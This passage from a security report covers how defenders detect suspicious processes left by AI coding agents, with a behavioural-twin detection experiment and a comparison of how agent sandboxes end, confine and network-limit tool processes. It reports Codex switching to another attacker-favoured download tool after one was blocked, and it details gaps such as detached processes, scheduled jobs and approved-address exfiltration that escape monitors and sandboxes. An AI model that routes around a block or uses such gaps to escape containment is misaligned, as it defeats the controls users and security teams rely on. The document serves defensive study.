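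Elastic's rule *First Time Python Created a LaunchAgent or LaunchDaemon* limits repeats by alerting only on the first case on a machine within seven days. It also records whether the new service starts as soon as launchd loads it and whether launchd will keep it alive. Another Elastic rule, *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass*, detects agents that run without the usual prompts. Elastic rates this rule's noise as high, so the condition is more useful for ranking other alerts than as a separate alert.

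### Joining alerts automatically

Elastic has also tried to automate some of the work that its analysts did by hand. In February 2026, it published a rule that escalated any alert from a process descended from an agent, except for four named kinds of alert. The version of 25 November excludes nine kinds and escalates only if processes descended from the same agent have triggered at least two different detections. Two different detections are better evidence of trouble than one, although a busy agent can easily trigger both during legitimate work.

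The rule runs every five minutes and searches the previous nine minutes of events. This window suits an attack in which a tool steals a password and immediately uploads it, but the rule can't connect events from 20 July with events from 23 July. The published query also identifies an agent from processes whose events list it as their parent during those nine minutes. If the agent exited an hour ago, the rule can miss an alert from a process further down its tree, even though the monitor recorded the ancestry. Analysts still need to search a longer period to find slow or detached activity.

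### How ordinary agents set off alarms

Alerts on processes started by coding agents are common, and many are false. On the Mac in the Elastic case, the rule for child processes also recorded a command that printed Claude Code's login token from the system's password store. Claude Code's documentation describes this as normal behaviour, although it looks like theft.

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examines a week of alerts from customers' Windows machines in June. Measured by the number of machines affected, 56.2% of the blocked actions by processes under AI agents involved accessing credentials and 28.8% involved running programs. In one case, a popular package of skills decrypted browser logins so that Claude Code could operate a browser. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless, but thinks its software was right to block it because thieves decrypt browser logins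 in the same way.

In another case, OpenAI's agent Codex tried to download Python from the official Python website with a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. When Sophos' software blocked the attempt, the agent switched to another such tool. Analysts used to treat this kind of persistence as a sign of a human attacker.

Persistence rules accounted for less than 4.1% of the blocks. This suggests that agents create start-up entries much less often than they touch credentials, so an alert for every new entry may be practical. But the percentage also depends on which rules Sophos has, and Sophos doesn't report how many of the blocks were false alarms. In the one case it describes, Cursor tried to write a script called Launch-EZConvert-ConsoleOnly into the Windows start-up folder. Sophos' software blocked the attempt, and the analysts couldn't confirm what the script was for.

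A narrow exception to a detection rule can remove a lot of noise. Elastic's rule *Execution via OpenClaw Agent* alerts when OpenClaw starts a shell or certain other programs. According to a change note from Elastic (2026), two commands for looking up network settings caused 99% of that rule's noise. Another change cut noise by 74% for a rule about agents opening sensitive files. Exceptions like these are safe only if the ignored action is harmless no matter who performs it.

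Real attacks can look just as ordinary. Field Effect, a security company, found that a Cursor agent on a Mac had downloaded and run AMOS Stealer, a program that steals passwords. It notes that coding agents also typically download scripts and open many files quickly. Its analysts first noticed commands that fetched and ran a file from an untrusted source, then found that others had already linked the domain to fake guides for fixing Claude Code. In this case, the domain was better evidence than the process tree. The Hacker News (2026) writes more generally that harmless agents, hijacked agents and agents run by attackers now produce the same kinds of events.

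### The behavioural-twin experiment

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, measured how often rules raise false alarms when they are based on process shape, meaning which processes started which and whether they have network connections. They were looking for AI agents that employees use on Windows laptops without their company's approval, not for malicious tools.

Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", a program that does exactly the same things but talks to an ordinary web service instead of a language model. If β(p) is the observable behaviour of a program p, and a detector f uses only β, then

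β(a) = β(b) implies f(a) = f(b)

The detector must either flag both an agent and its twin or miss both. Canale and Soulis call this trivial. The practical question is how many ordinary programs resemble an agent closely enough to cause the same problem.

Elastic tested two rules. The narrow rule flags a program such as Python or Node.js if it has a connection on port 443, which encrypted web traffic normally uses, and a shell as a child or grandchild process. The broad rule flags any program that meets those two conditions.

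The test used 12 artificial agents. Most kept a connection to a real model provider and sent a harmless command to a shell every five seconds. For comparison, Canale and Soulis ran the scripts of three agents against the Python package registry, the npm registry and a Microsoft business service, with identical process trees and timing. Six other harmless programs did ordinary work, such as installing packages or compiling code. The rules checked each program about once a second for 24 seconds, in five runs with ordinary permissions and five with administrator rights.

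Canale and Soulis ran the tests with an AI coding agent, and an early run attributed one test's MCP server to that agent, which really was its ancestor. They therefore started every test through a short-lived launcher. Once the launcher exited, the test processes had no running ancestor, so the agent could no longer affect the results. A detached process can lose its link to an agent in the same way.

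In the table, a program counts as flagged if it was flagged in most of the five runs with ordinary permissions. Agent Detector, the researchers' own system, combines process shape with other evidence, mainly a list of known AI services.

| Detector | Agents caught (of 12) | Twins flagged (of 3) | Other harmless programs flagged (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
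| Narrow shape rule | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Broad shape rule | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Both shape rules flagged four of the nine harmless programs, a false-positive rate of 44%. Three of these were the twins, which the researchers built to fool such rules. The fourth was npm installing a package, which downloads files and starts a shell. Without the twins, the rate would be one in six. Nine programs are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 79%. On the researchers' workstation, the broad rule also flagged the editor VS Code and Windows Explorer, which displays the desktop and folders.

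Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its accuracy. Canale and Soulis corrected the system after seeing its mistakes on some of the same tests, and it caught two of the agents in only three of the five runs. With administrator rights, it caught 11 of the 12 agents. They also scanned each agent within seconds of its start, while Windows still had a record of which named service an address belonged to. That record soon expires, and in normal use Agent Detector scans only once an hour. When they followed agents connected to four providers for six minutes, it identified the service in only 168 of 288 scans. It also missed an agent that reached its model through a service that wasn't on the list.

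### What transfers to malicious tools

The error rates don't transfer, because detecting an agent's usual process shape is a different task from detecting theft. The twin argument still applies, since a malicious tool can have the same process shape as a legitimate one. Harmless processes can also look like evidence of malware, as the orphaned ones on McMahon's laptop did during the LiteLLM incident.

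A defender can use evidence that the two shape rules ignored, such as which files a program opened. Canale and Soulis also didn't test detailed timing, which they accept might separate real agents from other software. Their remedy, identifying the service at the other end of the connection, only partly works for malicious tools. An unfamiliar address is a good reason to investigate, but a thief can also use a well-known service.

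Suppose Claude Code installs a LaunchAgent that copies a folder to a popular cloud storage service every night. This could be a backup to the user's own account or theft through somebody else's, and the process tree, files, schedule and provider can be the same in both cases. An analyst can use the process tree to establish that the LaunchAgent came from the agent and not from, say, an editor's update, and can see from its settings that it will run again after the agent exits. To find out whether the copying is malicious, the analyst also has to learn whose account it is and whether the user asked for it.

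A company can sometimes act without settling that question. If it forbids agents to create start-up entries, the ancestry of the process that wrote the entry is enough to show that the agent broke the rule. Sophos' software stopped Cursor's start-up script on similar grounds, without anyone knowing what the script was for. The drawback is that some developers will have to install their background services themselves.

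## Sandboxes that end every process when the session closes

When a session closes, an agent application can end every process its tools started. Nobody then has to decide whether a leftover process is malicious, a question Elastic couldn't answer about the developer's Mac. But the application has to find those processes first, and the usual ways of stopping a program miss detached ones. Current agent sandboxes are also better at limiting what a process can reach than at ending it.

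### Why stopping the tool server isn't enough

If the agent application kills only the tool server, any child process the server started can keep running.

An application can do better by starting the server in its own process group and later signalling the whole group. According to *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI's Codex has code that sends the group SIGTERM, waits briefly, and then sends SIGKILL to anything still running. The signals also reach orphaned processes, because a process stays in its group when its parent exits.

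Killing processes by group doesn't reach a process that has moved to a group or session of its own. *Sandbox*, a design document for the code editor Zed, calls the method unreliable for this reason. Zed's developers considered forbidding programs to leave their group, but rejected the idea because the macOS sandbox can't filter such requests and a ban on Linux would break ordinary programs such as ssh.

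A Linux process can also set a parent-death signal, which the kernel sends it when its parent ends. This works even if the agent application crashes without running its cleanup code. But child processes don't inherit the setting. If the weather server from the first section has the setting and the agent application dies, the kernel kills the server. The "sleep" process that the server started keeps running because it doesn't have the setting.

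The kernel sends the signal when the thread that created the process ends, so a server can die too early if the application started it from a short-lived thread. If the parent dies just before the child requests the signal, no signal comes. The sandbox in Bazel, Google's build tool, therefore checks immediately after the request that the parent is still alive.

processx, a package for starting programs from the R language, offers the parent-death signal only on Linux. On every platform, it can instead use a supervisor, a separate process that ends those programs if R crashes.

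### Boundaries that every descendant inherits

A more reliable method is to put the tool inside a boundary that its descendants can't easily leave, and then end everything inside it.

On Linux, one such boundary is a PID namespace, a set of processes with its own numbering. The first process is number 1 inside the namespace and has an ordinary number outside. Every process it starts, directly or indirectly, belongs to the namespace. When the first process exits for any reason, the kernel sends SIGKILL to all the others. Starting a new session doesn't protect a process, because the kernel chooses which processes to kill by namespace, not by group or parent.

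It therefore matters which program is first and when it exits. Bubblewrap, the Linux program that both agent sandboxes below rely on, normally runs a small helper as the first process. The helper waits until every other process has exited, so one sleeping leftover can keep the namespace alive long after the main command has finished. Bubblewrap has an option that prevents this by using the parent-death signal to kill the helper when the program that launched it exits. Docs.rs' *agent-code-lib 0.16.1*, the documentation of a library for building agents, describes a sandbox that uses this option so that it "dies with the agent". Bazel's sandbox also sets the parent-death signal on the first process of its namespace. The signal kills only that process, and the kernel then kills the others in the namespace.

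A control group, another Linux boundary, is a set of processes that the kernel manages together, often to limit their memory or processor time. A child process joins its parent's control group, and starting a new session or getting a new parent doesn't remove it. In Zed's design, each terminal has its own control group. When the terminal closes, Zed freezes the group so that no member can start another process, kills every member and deletes the group. Since 2021, Linux has also been able to kill a whole group in one operation. Bazel can also put the first process of its PID namespace in a control group.

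If control groups belong to the user's own account, a process with that account's permissions may be able to move from its group to another of the user's groups. Zed calls its method "a hard guarantee" on the grounds that a process needs a special privilege to leave its group, which is too strong in this case. A sandbox can prevent such moves by making the control-group files read-only.

On Windows, an application can group processes in a job object and end them all with one call. A process's children join its job by default. The application can also set the job so that Windows ends every member when the last handle (open reference) to the job closes. Windows closes a program's handles when it crashes, so this works even after a crash if the agent application holds the only handle. Processes can escape if the application uses the setting that lets members break away from the job. The Model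 Context Protocol specification also lets an application shut down a server with the TerminateProcess call, but that ends only the server itself.

macOS has no public equivalent, so Zed's design uses the sandbox rules as a marker. A child process inherits the rules of Seatbelt, the sandboxing system built into macOS, and can't remove them. Zed gives each terminal a unique pair of file paths, one that its processes may read and one that they may not. When the terminal closes, Zed does the following:

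1. It kills the terminal's process group, which ends most of the processes.
2. It goes through every process under the user's account and asks the system whether that process may read each of the two paths.
3. It kills every process with the right combination of answers.
4. It repeats the search until it finds none, in case a process started a child just before it died.

The search ignores zombies, which could otherwise keep the loop going forever.

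Apple has two better tools for this, but Zed can't easily use them. One is an internal feature for grouping processes, which other companies' applications can't use. The other is a framework that reports every new process. Apple intends it for security products and must approve a program before that program can use it.

### What happens to the weather tool

The table shows whether a process that the weather server leaves running survives after the session closes. This applies when the server has its own process group and the parent-death signal is SIGKILL.

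| Method | Hidden thread in the server | Ordinary child process | Detached process | Job given to the system's scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the server only | Ends | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Parent-death signal on the server | Ends | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Kill the server's process group | Ends | Ends | Survives | Survives |
| PID namespace, control group, job object or Zed's search on macOS | Ends | Ends | Ends | Survives |

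The scheduled job survives every method because the scheduler starts it outside the boundary. Zed's document argues that a process can't escape its search without losing the inherited rules. That is right for processes that the tool starts, but a program that launchd starts never inherits the rules.

### What the two agent sandboxes cover

Claude Code builds its sandbox on sandbox-runtime, an open-source package from Anthropic. The table compares that sandbox with Codex's, based on Anthropic's documentation and two OpenAI pages, *Sandbox* and *Agent approvals & security*. WSL2 is a Linux environment that runs on Windows.

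| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and their child processes | Inside, if the user turns the sandbox on | Inside by default |
| Local MCP servers | Outside | OpenAI doesn't say |
| Hooks | Outside | OpenAI doesn't say |
| Systems | macOS, Linux, WSL2 | macOS, Linux, WSL2, Windows |
| Where commands can write by default | The working folder and a temporary folder | The working folder and temporary folders |
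| Network access by default | Only to addresses that the user or a rule has approved | None |

The second row matters most for the cases in 2025 and 2026. The npm and PyPI packages with remote shells were MCP servers, and the malicious LiteLLM version reached McMahon's laptop through one. Claude Code's sandbox would not have contained any of them. It would apply to a skill's script, because the agent runs the script as a shell command.

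Anthropic's remedy is to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or sandbox-runtime, so that the servers and hooks also start inside the boundary. A user can also wrap a single server, for example with the third-party version of sandbox-runtime described in PyPI's *Sandbox Runtime (Python)*.

Neither company's user documentation states what happens to a process still running when a sandboxed command ends. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, an audit of version 0.0.65, found that the package leaves it to the calling program to end processes. An early Windows version of the package uses a job object, but Claude Code runs commands on Windows without a sandbox unless the user works in WSL2.

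Codex is better documented on Linux, where OpenAI's code gives sandboxed commands their own PID namespace by default. For Windows, Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes running commands under special local accounts with restricted permissions, which all descendant processes inherit. It doesn't mention job objects or any other way of ending those descendants, so a leftover process on Windows may keep running, though confined.

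Confining a leftover process isn't a good substitute for ending it. Zed's document points out that the process keeps the permissions it had when it started. If the user later saves a password in a folder that the old rules allowed, the process can read it, even if the user has since tightened the rules for new sessions.

### How coding agents have left their own servers running

Cleaning up MCP servers has proved difficult even when they are not malicious. Vaughan traced one failure in Codex to the routine that runs when a subagent (a helper agent with its own task) finishes. Each subagent started a new copy of every MCP server the user had configured, and the routine ended the subagent's shell commands but not those servers.

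One user with five configured servers found 1,537 leftover Node.js processes and 1,319 zombies, which together took up about 37 gigabytes of memory. In another report, from April 2026, 213 pairs of processes from a server that controls a web browser took up 13.6 gigabytes. The proposed 11-line fix would have made Codex use the process-group cleanup it already had. The reports were still open on 18 April.

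Vaughan writes that such servers persist indefinitely, but a user's forum post, *STDIO MCP Servers (Docker cmd) per sub-agent never release*, says that servers launched through Docker stayed until the user exited Codex.

Cursor has had a similar problem. Aniket_B counted seven orphaned processes after restarting the editor once and 42 after the fifth restart (*MCP Process Leak / Orphaned Children on Restart*). Someone replying on Cursor's forum called it a known issue.

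### Listing the survivors before ending them

An application could record every remaining process before killing it, so that the cleanup also helps detect hidden background work. Neither sandbox has this feature, and the design described next is a proposal.

On Linux, it could work like this:

1. The application creates a control group for the session. Inside it, each tool server, shell command and declared background task gets a smaller group of its own.
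2. When the session closes, the application closes the servers' inputs, stops the declared tasks and gives them all a few seconds to exit.
3. It freezes the session's group and lists every process still in it, with its program, arguments, start time and open connections.
4. It removes zombies and any late members of the declared tasks' groups from the list, and saves the rest.
5. It kills everything in the session's group.

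If L is the set of processes still alive at step 3, Z the zombies and D the processes that belong to declared tasks, the record contains

U = L − (Z ∪ D)

The weather server exits when its input closes, and the sleep process remains. Its parent is now process 1, so the parent can't be used to trace where it came from, but it is still in the weather server's control group. The record would show that the weather server left "sleep 3600" behind with no open connections. For the malicious PyPI packages, the record could have shown a Python process and a shell connected to a stranger's machine.

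A group also keeps a declared task and any wrapper that started it together, which avoids the problem Li and colleagues found with task IDs.

Most entries in this record would probably be servers that failed to exit, as in Codex and Cursor. The application could recognise those because it had launched them. A process it did not launch deserves more attention, particularly if it has an open connection or if the same tool had never left a process behind before.

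An analyst would then want to know what the user had asked for. OpenAI says an AI system already compares each security alert about Codex with the agent's logs, including the original request and the approvals, and passes its analysis to the security team. The same kind of system could review a list of surviving processes. In a serious case, the application could leave the process frozen instead of killing it, because killing it erases its memory and any evidence there.

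The closest thing in use is a cleanup routine in OpenClaw. OpenClaw saves the identity of each Codex server process it starts and of that process's parent. Before starting another, it looks for saved processes whose parent has exited. It compares their start times, process groups and, if saved, command lines, so that it doesn't kill an unrelated program that has reused the process ID. It then ends the orphan and any descendants it can find. The routine looks only for leftovers of processes that OpenClaw registered, so it wouldn't find a detached process that a weather tool had started secretly.

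The proposed check would also miss some malicious behaviour. It can't list a process that exited before the session closed. It also misses a hidden thread, which disappears when its server exits in step 2, and a scheduled job, which is outside the session's group. If a session stays open for days, the check runs late, so an application should repeat it after every shell command, when a skill's script should have finished.

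### Harm that ending a process can't undo

Credential theft can take seconds, as the LiteLLM attack showed, so even a perfect cleanup at the end of the session may come too late. After the theft, the user can only replace the stolen passwords and keys.

Cleaning up after each shell command also does nothing about a thread in a server that is still in use.

Changes to files, such as evilweather's added SSH key or a new LaunchAgent, also remain after the session ends. To prevent such harm, the sandbox has to stop the tool while it is running.

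### Limits on writing files

Both sandboxes stop commands from writing outside a few folders. This blocks most persistence, because the SSH key file, the crontab and the LaunchAgents folder are normally outside those folders. The operating system applies the limit to child processes too, so a script can't avoid it by starting a detached child.

Some files in the working folder are dangerous for an agent to change, so both sandboxes protect them separately. Claude Code's sandbox denies writes to Claude Code's settings, skills, hooks and list of MCP servers, and to shell start-up files and Git hooks. It would have stopped the project-init skill's set-up script from adding a hook to Claude Code's settings. Codex protects its own settings folder and the folder where Git keeps a project's history. Neither sandbox's protected list includes AGENTS.md, the guidance file that carried an instruction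 from one session to the next in the AgentLoupe test. An agent often has good reason to edit that file.

A program can send systemd a request through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same machine, without writing a file. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox can block new Unix sockets only if the user has installed an optional filter. Anyone who relies on the sandbox to stop scheduled jobs should install the filter.

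### Limits on outgoing connections

These sandboxes restrict reading much less than writing. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read nearly the whole computer by default, including files with passwords and keys, and it has no built-in list of credentials to block. Wiesen says Codex can also read files almost anywhere by default. Unless the user adds rules, only the limit on outgoing connections prevents theft.

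On Linux, Claude Code puts each sandboxed command in a separate network namespace with no connection to the machine's network. The command can reach the internet only through a proxy that checks the name of each destination against a list. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks nearly everything except the proxy.

On Linux, this sandbox would have obstructed the better-polymarket skill in two ways. The skill's download used curl, which goes through the proxy, so in the ordinary mode the user would have had to approve an unfamiliar address. Its remote shell connected directly from Bash, and that connection would have had no route out of the sandbox.

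The protection is weaker in the mode that skips permission prompts. In that mode, the sandbox by default allows connections to any address the user hasn't blocked, and the agent can rerun a failed command outside the sandbox without asking. The Claude Code sessions on Elastic's Mac ran in this mode, so turning the sandbox on might not have stopped them from installing the LaunchAgents. Separate settings prevent the rerun and block every address the user hasn't allowed.

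OpenAI's first Windows prototype shows why the operating system has to enforce limits on network access. The prototype changed settings that common tools read, so that Git and package installers would fail to connect. A program could ignore those settings and open its own connection, which Wiesen considered too risky. The current version runs commands under one of two special accounts, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing connections from one of them.

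Claude Code can also keep real passwords away from commands. It gives the command a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real value only when a request goes to an approved address. The placeholder resembles SkillDetonate's markers, but here the legitimate request still works. The proxy must decrypt the command's traffic to make the substitution. On macOS, the method works for environment variables but not for files, which the sandbox blocks instead.

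### What the limits cost

Of the sandbox's restrictions, the network limits disrupt ordinary background work the most. On Linux, every sandboxed command has its own localhost, the address that programs use to reach services on the same machine. An agent can start a development server in the sandbox, but the user's browser can't open the website. A sandboxed test also can't reach a database already running on the machine. On macOS, a setting allows local connections, but it gives the command access to every local service, including debuggers that don't require a password.

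Many database programs and plain ssh don't use the proxy, so they can't connect even to an approved address. Docker and the widely used file watcher Watchman don't work in Claude Code's sandbox. Codex turns the network off by default, so installing a package from the internet needs approval.

Users can get around these problems by listing commands that run outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that such a command has the user's full access. If the exception covers an interpreter or a script in the working folder, the agent can edit a file there and then run it with that same access. Letting the sandbox reach one more folder or address is often safer.

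If the sandbox ended every process after each command, an agent could not keep a development server running while it edited the website. The application therefore has to let declared tasks continue between commands and end them when the session closes.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program has to get through another layer to reach the host. Shutting down either one ends the processes inside it, but changes to folders shared with the host remain.

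Anthropic uses different sandboxes for different products, according to Willison's (2026) summary of the company's own account. Claude Cowork runs in a full virtual machine, while Claude Code uses the lighter Seatbelt and bubblewrap. Anthropic's web service uses gVisor, which handles a program's system calls itself instead of passing them straight to the host's kernel. Cloudflare's *Start a sandbox and run untrusted or generated code* documents a service that gives each sandbox a small virtual machine with its own kernel and network.

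Virtual machines are less convenient for an agent that has to work on the user's own project. Wiesen rejected Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, because Codex needs the user's real files and tools and the feature isn't available on Windows Home. Zed rejected using a virtual machine on macOS for now, partly because the virtual machine would run Linux, where Mac-only tools don't work.

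Neither kind of isolation protects what the user puts inside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container without Codex's own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything available in the container, including Codex's login.

### Known gaps

Sandboxes also have bugs. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* records that early versions of sandbox-runtime did not enforce the network limit when the user had approved no addresses, so a user who wanted the strictest policy could have had no limit. Anthropic fixed this in version 0.0.16.

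Data can also leave through an approved address. Willison notes that Anthropic overlooked a way to send data out through its own file service. Anthropic warns in its documentation of the same problem with broad entries such as github.com, where an attacker can also have an account.

Grida found that in version 0.0.65 of sandbox-runtime, all the commands that one copy manages share a single network policy. If a program runs several agents and gives one of them access to an address, the others get it too, unless the program runs a separate copy for each agent.

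The sandbox may also not be running, because Claude Code by default runs commands without it if a required package is missing or the system is unsupported. A company that depends on the sandbox can change a setting so that Claude Code does not start in these cases.
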